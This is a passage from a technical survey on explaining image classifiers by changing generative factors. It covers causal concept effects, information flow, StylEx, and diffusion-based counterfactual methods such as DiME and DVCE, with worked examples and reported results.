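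Goyal and colleagues tested both on the bars and on photographs of bathrooms and showers. They pasted an object cut from another photograph into some of the room photographs. They chose these rooms because they are easy to confuse. When the classes were easier to tell apart, the classifiers did not rely on the object, so there was no effect to measure.

| Share of each class with the factor | True effect | Decoder estimate | Encoder-decoder estimate | Observed difference | TCAV |
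| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red: 60% of horizontal bars, 40% of vertical | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Red: 98% and 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Red: 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Red: 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Object: 60% of bathrooms, 40% of showers | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Object: 95% and 5% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
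| Object: 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Object: 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.94 |

The decoder estimate was always within about 0.06 of the true effect. The observed difference was too high every time. TCAV measures a share of images, so its scores need not equal the effect, but they barely differ between an effect of 0.33 and one of 0.69.

The encoder-decoder estimate was often about half the true effect. In the fourth row it was 0.04 instead of 0.39, so a tester who relied on it would have concluded that colour barely affected the network's output. The paper does not explain these errors. Perhaps the code still contained some of the original colour, so that switching the concept only partly recoloured the bar.

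On coloured handwritten digits, both estimates came within 0.005 of true effects that ranged from 0.058 to 0.094. Estimates made with a convolutional VAE were 8 to 49% closer to the true effects than those made with a simpler VAE, so the quality of the generator matters even for digits.

The researchers trained classifiers to distinguish women from men in photographs of celebrities and estimated the effect of blonde hair. The true effect was unknown, so they compared their estimates with those from StarGAN, an image editor known to change hair colour realistically. The encoder-decoder estimates were within about 0.01 of StarGAN's, and the decoder estimates were up to 0.09 higher. This is weaker evidence than the other tests provide, because the StarGAN estimates also come from comparing real photographs with generated ones, and both methods could be wrong in the same way.

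Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks for when a concept's true effect is unknown. The first treats the class label itself as the concept, which should have a large effect. For the digits, the measured effect was 0.152, where the upper limit was about 0.2. The second uses a meaningless concept assigned at random, which should have no effect, and the measured effect was 0.003. They caution that passing these checks does not prove an estimate correct. The second check cannot detect a method that underestimates effects, which was the problem with the bars.

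### When one factor causes another

Changing a single factor sometimes produces an impossible picture. *Causal-Adapter* includes a test on images of a pendulum and its shadow. If an editor changes the pendulum's angle, the shadow has to move too.

Parafita and Vitrià handle this with a causal graph. The tester must supply the graph and the factor values for every training image. For each factor, a small neural network takes the values of the factor's direct causes and outputs a probability distribution, such as a 70% chance of one shape and 30% of another. To intervene, the tester sets one factor, draws new values for all factors downstream of it, and leaves the rest unchanged.

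The counterfactual procedure in the sprinkler example also kept the noise terms fitted to that day. Parafita and Vitrià skip this step because the noise in their model is only used to draw random values, and keeping it can arbitrarily favour some values. Instead, they draw many possible outcomes and average the classifier's scores. The average describes what would typically happen to an image like this one, which may differ from what would have happened to this particular image.

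A generator then has to turn the new factor values into an image. Parafita and Vitrià say that it must start from the original image, preserve everything the graph doesn't cover, and be able to produce combinations that are rare in the data, since an intervention can create them. They considered three generators from the period and found none adequate. CausalGAN could not start from a given image. Fader Networks and AttGAN could, but their images got worse as more attributes changed, and their training penalised unusual combinations such as a woman with a moustache.

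They therefore replaced the generator with a lookup in 3D Shapes, a dataset of 480,000 rendered scenes that contains every combination of six factors. They sampled the scenes so that floor colour depended on a hidden "type", which the classifier had to predict. They also kept only scenes of medium brightness, which made wall colour correlate with floor colour and so with the type, although the type did not affect the walls. For one misclassified scene, they tried every value of each factor and drew 100 outcomes for each. Only changing the floor colour corrected the prediction. The lookup guarantees correct images, but it works only if every combination has already been rendered.

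### Carrying effects along or holding them fixed

Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020), in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, built a test in which the right image is known even when one factor causes another. They used Morpho-MNIST, a set of tools for altering handwritten digits, and made thicker digits brighter:

thickness = 0.5 + noise₁

intensity = 191 × σ(0.5 × noise₂ + 2 × thickness − 5) + 64

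The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, so intensity lies between 64 and 255. For a digit with thickness 2 and noise₂ = 0, the intensity is about 115. If we raise the thickness to 3 and keep the noise the same, the intensity rises to about 204.

Now imagine a classifier whose score for "8" falls by 0.05 for each extra unit of thickness and rises by 0.002 for each extra unit of intensity. The effect of thickening the digit depends on what happens to the intensity:

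| Intervention | Thickness | Intensity | Change in score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 | 115 | 0 |
| Thicken the digit and let intensity follow | 3 | 204 | +0.13 |
| Thicken the digit and hold intensity fixed | 3 | 115 | −0.05 |

Both answers are correct, although they have opposite signs. Letting intensity change with thickness tests how the classifier would score thicker handwriting of this kind, while holding intensity fixed tests how it responds to thickness itself. A report that "thickness has an effect of 0.13" is therefore incomplete without the intervention used.

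Pawlowski and colleagues trained three models on these digits and used each to thicken the digits by two units. They compared the results with exact counterfactuals, in which thickening a digit also brightens it. The model with the full causal graph had an average pixel error of 17.6. A second model treated thickness and intensity as unrelated, so it thickened the digits without brightening them, and its error was 31.8. A third, in which neither factor affected the image, left the digits unchanged and had an error of 41.6.

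All three models reproduced the original digits about equally well, with errors between 4.26 and 4.50, and the second did so slightly better than the full model. A tester who compared only these errors would have missed the difference in the models' counterfactuals.

### Attributions for attributes instead of pixels

*Causal Generative Explainers Using Counterfactual Inference* (Taylor-Melanson, Sadeghi and Matwin, 2024) uses such models to explain a digit classifier. Its method scores the importance of thickness, intensity and slant, although the classifier receives only pixels. For each combination of attribute values, a generator draws four digits in different random styles, and the method averages the classifier's outputs for them. This average depends only on the attributes, so ordinary attribution software for tabular data can analyse it. The paper uses SHAP, which estimates Shapley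 values.

Slant and thickness ranked as the most important attributes, and intensity mattered less. A VAE and a GAN with an encoder gave similar rankings but different importance values. The study compares the two generators with each other, not with exactly redrawn digits, so it does not establish which values are more accurate.

In another experiment, the researchers let intensity change with thickness and looked for the smallest set of pixels that would preserve the classification. Thicker digits needed fewer pixels, but so did brighter digits, and thickening a digit brightens it. Taylor-Melanson and colleagues therefore attribute the result to intensity rather than to thickness itself. The SHAP analysis passes thickness and intensity to the generator as separate inputs, so it can vary one without the other. The two experiments therefore measure different effects of thickness, and their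 results need not agree.

An average effect also does not show how often a change would alter the label. Bjøru and colleagues calculate this with the "probability of sufficiency", the probability that adding a factor would produce the label in an image that has neither. They apply it to classifiers of celebrity faces. If the causal equations are uncertain, they can report the range of probabilities compatible with the data.

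### Rendered scenes and planted dependences

Newer tests use far more realistic images. For *MAPS*, Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,618 detailed 3D models of objects from 560 ImageNet classes. Their software controls nine factors in each rendering, including camera position, lighting and background colour. They tested 20 classifiers on objects from 100 of the classes, with 5,000 renderings of each object. For every classifier and object, they fitted a regression that predicts the classifier's margin, which is the raw score of the correct class minus the highest raw score of any other class. The factors vary independently across the renderings, which removes the correlations found in photographs.

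Camera distance and elevation were among the three strongest influences for all 20 classifiers. Two classifiers with the same accuracy, ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet, differed markedly in how they responded to background saturation and the strength of the light. The ranking depends partly on the ranges the researchers chose, because they scaled each factor by how much it varied in the renderings. A narrower range of distances would probably have made distance look less important. The software cannot yet change an object's texture or put something in front of it.

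Galella and colleagues know exactly how their scenes differ, but have to measure what the classifiers rely on. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built the dependence into the classifier instead. They made 130 detectors, each of which lowers its score if a chosen attribute is missing. One detects birds but gives them lower scores unless there is a beach in the background. An agent based on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet then tried to work out each rule by generating and editing images and checking the scores. When a second language model compared the agent's descriptions with the true rules, it chose them over those of three simpler methods about 60% of the time.

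The agent did worse on combinations of attributes. In five extra detectors, the full score required two attributes at once, such as a bench that was both wooden and on a beach. The agent found both attributes in 80% of these cases. In another five, either attribute was enough, and it found both in only 20%. Li and colleagues think the agent probably stopped searching once it had found one. As with the four-pixel classifier, changing one factor at a time can miss this kind of dependence, so CaCE can miss it too. The agent's language model is now several generations old, which may partly explain the low success rate.

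CaCE can also miss a factor whose opposite effects cancel in the average. *DECAF* (You, 2026) used 3D Shapes to train classifiers in which changing the wall reversed the effect of an object's colour, and others in which the effect stayed the same or disappeared. A tester can tell these classifiers apart by reporting the colour effect separately for each wall context.

Even a factor with a known effect can be hard to name. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) tested its method on synthetic images with eight pairs of features, to compare each concept's estimated importance with its measured effect. For two of the pairs, the concepts the researchers expected were not significantly important. The images they designed as "striped" and "solid" matched the concepts "bars" and "cube" better.

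### From simple images to photographs

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) argues that photographs have no ground-truth explanation because a network may use cues that people would not expect. It therefore tests explanations on coloured shapes placed over busy drawings, and assumes that the network looks at the shapes. Such assumptions are risky. In the experiment with coloured bars, the network ignored colour when colour predicted the class in 90% of images, but used it when the figure was 98%. Knowing how someone made the training images is not enough to know what a network learned from them, so researchers have to measure the true effect by changing the images and running the network.

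Poor results on simple images are a good reason to distrust a method on photographs, which have more factors to confuse and give a generator more ways to fail. Good results on simple images are weaker evidence that the method will work on photographs. The encoder-decoder estimate was accurate for coloured digits but missed most of the effect of colour in one set of plain bars, so its accuracy did not depend simply on how complicated the images were. A tester would need to check the generator again for each new kind of image and each new factor.

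Photographs allow exact tests of factors that can be cut out and pasted. In the ImageNet-9 collection, researchers placed the same foreground object on different backgrounds. DECAF gradually reveals two versions of an image from a common uninformative starting point and records how the classifier's scores differ along the way. Differences in the same direction as the final difference count as "evidence" that the classifier uses the factor. After being checked on 3D Shapes, the method was used with ImageNet-9 to test 72 classifiers.

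You's experiment on 3D Shapes used classifiers trained to recognise objects whose shape was correlated with the wall colour. You then reversed the correlation and measured how much accuracy the classifiers lost. This loss had a correlation of 0.936 with the evidence for wall colour minus the evidence for shape. On ImageNet-9, You tried to identify the photographs in which a new background changed the label or greatly lowered the probability of the correct class. The chance that such a photograph scored higher than one without this change was 0.930 using DECAF's evidence and 0.960 using the plain difference between the classifier's final scores before and after the background swap. The plain difference had an advantage because the change to be identified was itself a change in the final output. Still, for a factor that a tester can swap exactly, comparing the classifier's output before and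 after the swap works on photographs as it does on bars.

Changing factors without an outline, such as age or soft light, still requires a generator, and testers seldom have a true image to compare with its output. For brain scans, Pawlowski and colleagues suggest approximating one by scanning the same person again a few years later and comparing that scan with the one the model predicted.

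## Experiments with latent factors learned by a generator

The tests with coloured bars and rendered scenes changed factors that someone had listed in advance, so they could miss factors nobody had thought of. A generator trained with guidance from the classifier's output can instead learn the factors itself, and people can name them afterwards.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues proposed a method of this kind that needs no labelled attributes or causal graph of the scene. It does need the classifier's probability for each class, not just the predicted label, and the gradient, which describes how a small change in each pixel affects those probabilities.

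### Information flow from a factor to the label

The generator's code has K coordinates, α, for whatever affects the classifier's output and L coordinates, β, for everything else that varies in the images. The generator draws an image X = g(α, β), and the classifier gives it a label Y, so the arrows in the causal graph run from α and β to X and from X to Y. α and β have the same position in the graph, but they differ because training rewards the generator when α has a large influence on Y.

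The causal concept effect measures influence as a difference between two average scores, which can miss some effects. Imagine a classifier that accepts medium-sized screws and rejects small and large ones. Comparing small screws with large ones would suggest that size doesn't matter. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues instead use information flow, a measure that Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani introduced in 2008:

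I(α → Y) = average over α of Σ_y P(y | do(α)) log [P(y | do(α)) / Q(y)]

Here P(y | do(α)) is the probability of label y when the tester sets α and lets β vary at random, and Q(y) is the average of that probability over all values of α. The information flow is large if setting α makes the label much easier to predict.

Suppose a classifier labels objects by colour, and half of them are red and half blue. If α controls colour, setting it to red raises the probability of the label "red" from 0.5 to 1, so the information flow is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. If α controls shape, the probability stays at 0.5 and the information flow is 0.

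Mutual information, a standard measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, has the same formula as the causal measure, but with P(y | α) in place of P(y | do(α)). It normally measures correlation, but here it equals the causal measure because the generator draws α at random and independently of β. Nothing influences both α and the label, so images in which α happens to be 2 have the same distribution as images in which a tester sets it to 2. The method can therefore estimate a causal quantity by sampling. At each training step in the digit experiment below, it draws 100 values of α and 25 values of β for each, then averages the classifier's probabilities.

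This argument depends on the factors being independent, but in real images they often aren't. Suppose most of the training images show red squares or blue circles. A generator that varied colour and shape independently would draw too many blue squares. To match the data, the generator needs at least one coordinate that changes both colour and shape, and we can't tell from that coordinate's information flow which of the two the classifier uses.

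Averaging over β can also hide opposite effects that cancel, a weakness the causal concept effect shares. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues describe a variant that conditions on β and would detect such effects, but their main experiments use the simpler version.

### The linear case

The generator learns by maximising

I(α; Y) + λ · D

where D measures how closely the generated images match the real ones, and λ is the weight of that term. Without D, the generator could learn to draw images that move the classifier's output but resemble nothing in the data.

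O'Shaughnessy and colleagues solve a simple case exactly. Each "image" is a point x whose coordinates follow independent standard bell curves. The classifier computes P(Y = 1 | x) = Φ(a·x), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The vector a is the classifier's normal vector, which is perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes. The generator is linear too:

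x = w_α α + W_β β + noise

Changing α moves x along the direction w_α, and the columns of W_β are the directions for the other factors. For a given α, the probability of label 1 is

P(Y = 1 | α) = Φ(α (a·w_α) / √(1 + s²))

where s² is the variance that β and the noise add to a·x. By symmetry, each label has an overall probability of 1/2 whatever directions the generator learns. The mutual information is therefore highest when knowing α makes the label as certain as possible. For directions of fixed length, this happens when w_α points along a, which makes the numerator largest, and when every direction in W_β is perpendicular to a, which makes s² smallest. If the directions in W_β are also perpendicular to one another, the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly, so the two terms don't conflict and the solution is the same for every positive λ.

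The effect of α on the label depends on the direction w_α. For example, let a = (2, 0), give both directions length 1 and ignore the noise. If w_α points along a, then setting α to 1 gives label 1 a probability of Φ(2) = 0.98. If we rotate both directions by 45 degrees, a·w_α falls to 1.41 and s² rises to 2, so the probability is Φ(0.82) = 0.79. If we rotate them by 90 degrees, α has no effect and the probability is 0.5.

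Because of this rotation, fur colour and pose could not be recovered from unlabelled images alone, but the classifier now determines which direction α follows. If the classifier responds only to fur colour, α will control fur colour. If it responds equally to fur colour and pose, its normal vector lies halfway between them, and α will change both together. The learned factor then describes the classifier correctly, although a person would see two changes in the image.

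The two terms do conflict when a classifier requires two conditions at once. If there are only two latent factors, both causal, the influence term pulls both towards the direction in which the two conditions become true together. If λ is small, the factors end up nearly parallel and the generator no longer covers the data. A larger λ pushes them apart.

To choose the settings, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues first train with only β factors and add more until the match to the data stops improving. They then convert β factors into α factors one at a time, raising λ after each conversion until the match is about as good as before. They stop when another α factor adds little influence.

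### Digits and clothes

For real images, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues used a VAE as the generator. Their first classifier distinguished handwritten 3s from 8s with 99.6% accuracy. The procedure gave one causal factor and seven others. Varying the causal factor opened or closed the loops that distinguish a 3 from an 8, and the label changed with them. Varying the other seven changed features such as thickness and slant but not the label. LIME and three other attribution methods could only highlight pixels, which can't separate the loops from thickness and slant because the same pixels carry all three. The researchers judged this test only by looking at rows of redrawn digits.

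The second classifier labelled small pictures of clothes from Fashion-MNIST as T-shirts, dresses or coats, with 95.2% accuracy. This time there were two causal factors and four others. The researchers encoded each picture, replaced one coordinate of its code with a random value, redrew the picture and ran the classifier again. Randomising a causal factor lowered accuracy substantially, while randomising any of the other four made almost no difference. The researchers also measured accuracy on pictures encoded and redrawn without changing the code, to separate the effect of the factor from damage done by the VAE.

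The mutual information between the causal factors and the classifier's label reached 1.03, out of a maximum of about 1.10 for three classes (using natural logarithms). O'Shaughnessy and colleagues calculate that one could predict the label from the two causal factors alone with an error of less than 5%.

These results show that the training achieved its aim, but they are a weak test of the explanation. Randomising a causal factor can turn a T-shirt into a coat. The classifier then labels the new picture a coat, which counts as an error because the test still uses the original label. A perfect classifier's accuracy would fall in the same way. An experiment on a classifier with a known shortcut, such as recognising coats by a mark in the corner, would have tested whether the causal factors capture what the classifier uses or only what distinguishes the classes.

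### StylEx

*Explaining in Style* (2021), by Lang and colleagues, applied a similar idea to larger and more detailed images. Their system, StylEx, is built on StyleGAN2, a GAN that converts its code into many "style coordinates" and draws the image from them. Earlier work had found that single style coordinates often control single attributes. But a standard StyleGAN2 is trained without the classifier, so it may leave out details the classifier uses. For example, a GAN trained on retinal photographs might never draw the signs of a disease.

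StylEx therefore uses the classifier when training the generator. An encoder turns a photograph into a code, and the generator redraws the photograph from that code and the classifier's output. Training penalises differences between the original and the redrawn image in their pixels, in the features that a vision network computes, and in the classifier's outputs. As in any GAN, the generator also trains against a discriminator so that its images look real.

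A search called AttFind then looks for the style coordinates that matter for a class, such as "dog":

1. Take images that the classifier does not label "dog". Shift each style coordinate up and down in each image and record the change in the "dog" score.
2. Average the changes over the images and pick the coordinate and direction with the largest increase. Ignore coordinates that raise the score in both directions.
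3. Remove the images in which this shift raised the score by more than a set threshold.
4. Repeat with the remaining images until none are left or the list is long enough.

Removing images in the third step directs the search toward coordinates that explain the remaining cases. To explain one photograph, a tester can rank the listed coordinates by their effect on it, or adjust them one after another, keeping the earlier adjustments, until the label changes. For one diseased leaf, three changes each had only a small effect, but together they changed the label from "sick" to "healthy".

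Lang and colleagues used 1,000 images per classifier to test how often changing up to ten coordinates flipped the label. They compared StylEx with a standard StyleGAN2 searched by AttFind, and with an earlier search that picks the coordinates whose values differ most between labels.

| Classifier | StylEx | Standard StyleGAN2 with AttFind | Standard StyleGAN2 with earlier search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
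| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Cats or dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Diabetic eye disease | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The earlier search, which relies on correlation, did badly throughout. Even on the face classifiers it did badly, while AttFind flipped most labels using the same kind of generator, which is good evidence for choosing coordinates by intervention. Ten changes were seldom enough to flip the label between cat and dog because the animals differ in so many ways, but 40 changes flipped the label for 94% of the images.

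Training the generator with the classifier made almost no difference for faces but a large difference for retinas, where the standard generator had drawn only healthy ones. With StylEx, the top coordinates for the eye and leaf classifiers matched known signs of disease. Lang and colleagues stress that an edit that changes the classifier's output may reflect a bias in the classifier's training and doesn't imply that the true label would change.

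Other researchers had trouble repeating the work. In *[Re] Explaining in Style*, van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022) found gaps in the published information. Another replication with the same title had to rewrite the training procedure because its original code was missing.

### Directions in a pretrained GAN

In *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022) used a StyleGAN2 that others had already trained on faces and left it unchanged. They added a small network, the shift predictor, which takes a latent code and a list of desired attributes and returns a new code. A separate classifier checks whether the face generated from the new code has those attributes, and a penalty on the distance between the two codes keeps the face similar to the original.

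Alipour and colleagues explained a classifier trained on the label "attractive" in a collection of celebrity photographs. As factors they chose six other attributes that annotators had labelled in the collection, so the factors had names from the start: blonde hair, heavy makeup, baldness, moustache, youth and maleness.

Each attribute gets a necessity score and a sufficiency score. The necessity score is the probability that changing the attribute would remove the favourable label from a face that has it. The sufficiency score, which is similar to the quantity that Bjøru and colleagues calculate, is the probability that changing the attribute would produce the label for a face that lacks it. If making 100 faces labelled "unattractive" look younger changed the label to "attractive" for 40 of them, the sufficiency score of youth would be 0.4.

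The first test used a classifier with known weights, a logistic regression that computed "attractive" from the estimated attributes. The scores agreed with the weights. Adding baldness, a moustache or maleness, which had negative weights, often removed the label, and adding youth or makeup, which had positive weights, often produced it. This was an easy test, since the regression's inputs came from the attribute classifier whose outputs the shift predictor had learned to change. A classifier that takes the whole face as input may also respond to side effects of an edit. When the method was applied to a neural network of this kind, the scores again indicated that youth and makeup made the label more likely and baldness made it less likely, but the true effects were unknown.

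In the example images, changing one attribute often changed others. Alipour and colleagues see this as a strength, because the edited faces stay realistic and reflect how attributes occur together. But their causal model treats the six attributes as independent, and they concede that the method does not separate the attributes' effects. If adding a moustache also makes a face more masculine, the score for "moustache" includes some of the effect of masculinity.

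### Diffusion models and dictionaries of directions

Diffusion models have largely replaced these generators. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) calls them the standard and attributes this to their image quality and stable training. The counterfactual procedure from the sprinkler example can stay the same. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) fits the noise terms by running the diffusion process backwards to find the noise from which the model would reproduce a photograph, given the photograph's actual attributes. The model then generates a new image from the same noise with the attributes changed.

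A diffusion model has no short code with a coordinate for each factor, so researchers have to add one. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026), a workshop paper from January, takes the code from an existing foundation model, a large network trained on broad data for many uses. One example is CLIP, which learned to match images with captions and turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the content. A diffusion model then learns to draw images from embeddings, while a separate noise code keeps the details of the original photograph, such as its background.

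Bender and Morik get factors by choosing a "dictionary" of directions in the embedding space. If attribute labels are available, they rotate the coordinates to match the labels as closely as possible. Otherwise they use singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most. They can then edit an image by reversing its position along one direction and generating an image from the result.

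They tried the version without labels on artificial images of a small square, using an encoder trained on the four true factors. One direction controlled the square's brightness and another the background's. The other two mixed the square's horizontal and vertical positions, so the ambiguity of the rotated code recurred even though the encoder had learned the right factors.

In October 2026, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* extended the method with sparse autoencoders, which can provide many more directions than the embedding has coordinates. The researchers tested this on images that each contained about four of 1,000 possible three-digit numbers. Switching off one direction removed the corresponding number and left the neighbouring numbers intact.

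The October version can also rank every direction in a dictionary by its effect on a given classifier. It first fits a simple linear approximation of the classifier and keeps the few directions that the approximation uses. For each of these, it edits the images in which the shift should flip the label, redraws them and runs the real classifier on the results. A flip counts only if the real classifier's label changes and the redrawn image's embedding has moved in the intended direction. In one test, the number 128 determined the label and the researchers had planted the number 713 as a shortcut. These ranked as the top two of about a thousand directions, and no other direction produced a verified flip.

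### Changing the classifier's own activations

All of these methods change a generator's latent code, generate an image and run the complete classifier on it. A tester with access to the classifier's internals can instead change its activations and run only the remaining layers. This needs no generator, but it shows how the later layers respond to activations that may not arise from any image.

Some of the classifiers in the October paper are linear probes, which compute a label from a weighted sum of the values in a foundation model's embedding. The embedding is therefore an internal activation of the classifier as well as an input to the diffusion model. A tester can edit the embedding and pass it straight to the probe, or generate an image from it and run the whole classifier on that image. This allows a direct comparison of the two approaches.

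The researchers compared the two approaches as ways to stop a probe from relying on a shortcut. In the probe's training photographs, blonde hair went with gender 98% of the time. One approach deleted the gender direction from all embeddings and retrained the probe. The other generated images with the shortcut factor changed and added them to the training set with their original hair labels. On a balanced test set, editing the activations removed 22.6% of the remaining error, and training on the edited images removed 70.6%. For the artificial squares, the figures were 53.4% and 84.7%.

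The researchers explain that a foundation model represents a concept along several redundant directions. If one is deleted, the retrained probe can still learn the shortcut from the others. Changing gender in the image changes all these directions at once. A small effect from deleting one direction is therefore weak evidence that a classifier ignores the concept.

Predictions made from embeddings can also overstate an effect. The October paper examined a probe that distinguished fireboats from lifeboats, with jets of water planted as a shortcut. The linear stand-in predicted that shifting the water-jet direction would flip 444 images and that shifting a direction named "hertfordshire" would flip 309. After the researchers generated the images and ran the real classifier, 92 flips remained for the water jet and 4 for "hertfordshire". A tester who relied on the predictions alone would have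 ranked "hertfordshire" second. Some of the drop may come from the stand-in or the decoder, since this probe used a different foundation model from the one that supplied the embeddings.

### Who names a factor, and how much it changes

The name "hertfordshire" came from a program that labels directions automatically, and such names can be misleading. In a classifier of railway cars, the top direction was called "bin" but changed the body of the car. Another, called "tracks", corresponded to a central view down a receding railway line, often with no car in the picture. The classifier labelled such an empty line a freight car. The researchers found this by comparing images before and after each edit, and they describe their method as "a lens, not a source of semantics".

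O'Shaughnessy and colleagues don't expect their factors to match features that people would name. In StylEx, people name the coordinates after seeing what each one changes, and in a user study viewers mostly agreed on the names. Their agreement shows that an edit has one obvious effect, but viewers may miss fainter ones. Alipour and colleagues start from labels, so they don't have to name factors afterwards, but they can test only what the annotators listed.

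A direction's name also doesn't reliably identify the cause if the edit changes several things. Edits along the "tracks" direction often rebuilt the whole scene instead of adding rails. The researchers suspect, but have not tested, that railway pictures fall into many separate types, so the decoder has to jump between them, whereas faces form a single connected group. If such an edit flips the label, it shows that the classifier responds to something in the new scene, but a narrower edit or a mask is needed to find out what.

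### Whether the generator exaggerates

A latent factor's large influence on the classifier doesn't show that the generated images are realistic. A generator rewarded for changing the classifier's output may exaggerate a feature beyond what appears in any real photograph. The objective of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues allows this if λ is too small. They also explained the clothes classifier with a much smaller, poorer VAE. Its causal factor still changed the label, but the images only loosely resembled the training data.

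The January method of Bender and Morik has a more specific weakness. To explain a classifier, it moves an embedding z along a chosen direction v until the score of the linear stand-in has the opposite sign. If w contains the stand-in's weights, the required shift is

−2 (w·z) / (w·v)

Suppose the score w·z is 0.6 and the classifier gives fur colour a weight of 1 and pose a weight of 0.1. Changing the score to −0.6 takes a shift of −1.2 in fur colour or −12 in pose. Both edits flip the classification by construction, so a tester who only counted flips would conclude that the two factors have equal influence, even though the second edit would require a pose that no dog has.

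The October version limits each shift to the range of values found in real images and then checks whether the label flips. In the example, pose would probably fail this check. But the limit applies to one coordinate at a time, so an edit can still create an unusual combination, such as a level of makeup that is common among women but rare on a bearded face.

StylEx carries less of this risk during training because it rewards the generator for preserving the classifier's output when redrawing a photograph, not for changing it. The face results support this, since a generator trained without the classifier flipped almost as many labels. The retina results allow no such comparison because the standard generator drew no disease at all. Only the match with known symptoms suggests that StylEx drew real signs of disease there rather than patterns that happen to change the classifier's output. The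 search can still overstate effects because it picks the strongest coordinates from a long list, and larger shifts would probably flip more labels.

Planted shortcuts are a better check because they reveal both missed factors and false alarms. The October method did well on the images of numbers, but its encoder had been trained on the true factors. On photographs, a tester can compare the strength of an edited feature with its range in real images and measure how the classifier's score varies over that range.

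## Counterfactual images made with diffusion and flow models

The methods in the previous section change a factor and record what happens to the label. A tester can also choose a new label and search for the smallest realistic change to a photograph that produces it. This requires no list of factors, but someone has to work out from the finished image what changed.

*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) sets three requirements for a counterfactual image: the classifier must give it the chosen label with high probability, it must look like a natural image, and it must stay as close to the original as possible. Without the second requirement, the search would usually end at an adversarial example, an image whose label changes because of a pattern too faint for people to see. Such a pattern shows that the classifier is easy to fool, but not whether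 it recognises a bird by its beak or its feathers.

### Noising a photograph and denoising it towards another label

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiME, the first method to make counterfactual images with a diffusion model. It needs the classifier's gradient and a diffusion model trained on similar images without labels. To make an unsmiling face "smiling", DiME takes these steps:

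1. Add noise to the photograph, but stop well before the face disappears. DiME stops at step 60 of 200.
2. Estimate what the noisy image would look like without the noise.
3. Run the classifier on this clean estimate and compute the gradient of a loss. The loss is large if the classifier doesn't return "smiling" or if the estimate has moved far from the original photograph.
4. Remove a little noise, as the diffusion model normally would, and shift the result slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.
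5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left.
6. If the classifier still doesn't return "smiling", give its output more weight in the loss and start again.

The loss has three terms:

loss = λ_c × classification error + λ_p × perceptual distance + λ₁ × pixel distance

The perceptual distance compares features that a vision network computes from the two images. The pixel distance adds up the absolute differences between pixels, which favours changing a few pixels over changing all of them slightly. There is no separate term for realism, because the diffusion model makes the image look more like a photograph each time it removes noise.

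Starting from a partly noised photograph preserves its layout, but *Back to the Feature* (2025) notes that at low noise levels a diffusion model mostly forms local texture and no longer changes the global structure. A counterfactual search that starts this way could therefore miss a classifier's reliance on overall shape.

### Why the classifier needs a clean image

An ordinary classifier has learned from clean photographs, so its gradient on a noisy image is a poor guide to what the image needs. Jeanneret and colleagues demonstrated this by changing which image supplied the gradient and recording how often the label changed:

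| Image that supplies the gradient | Labels changed |
| --- | --- |
| None (denoising without the classifier) | 8.6% |
| The current noisy image | 19.7% |
| The original photograph, at every step | 70.0% |
| A clean estimate of the current image | 97.9% |

The original photograph is clean, but its gradient takes no account of the changes already made.

DiME obtains each clean estimate by running the whole remaining denoising process, which is slow. DVCE, the method of Augustin and colleagues, makes the estimate in a single step. A noisy image z is a mixture of the photograph x and random noise ε:

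z = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

The number a falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. If a is 0.64, a pixel with value 0.5 and noise of 1 becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. If the diffusion model then estimates the noise as 0.9, DVCE solves the equation for x and gets (1.0 − 0.6 × 0.9)/0.8 = 0.575. DiME uses the same equation to avoid tracing the gradient back through every denoising step, which would take too much memory. It treats the noise as fixed and divides the gradient by √a.

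Single-step estimates are blurrier and less reliable when there is a lot of noise. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) introduces FastDiME, a faster version of DiME that relies on these estimates. In *MaskDiME*, Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026) put them into DiME without any other safeguard, and the share of labels changed fell from 97.2% to 55.2%.

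Augustin and colleagues found that, even with a clean estimate and a diffusion model, the search can still produce something very like an adversarial example for an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Guided only by a Swin transformer's own gradient, DVCE barely altered a photograph of a ladybug, yet the transformer classified the result as a weevil with a probability of 0.99.

DVCE therefore brings in a second classifier, which its makers trained to resist adversarial examples. The gradients of such "robust" classifiers tend to correspond to visible features. DVCE follows the robust gradient as far as it can without straying more than 30 degrees from the tested classifier's own gradient. If the two are further apart, the direction is

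cos 30° × own gradient + sin 30° × perpendicular part of the robust gradient

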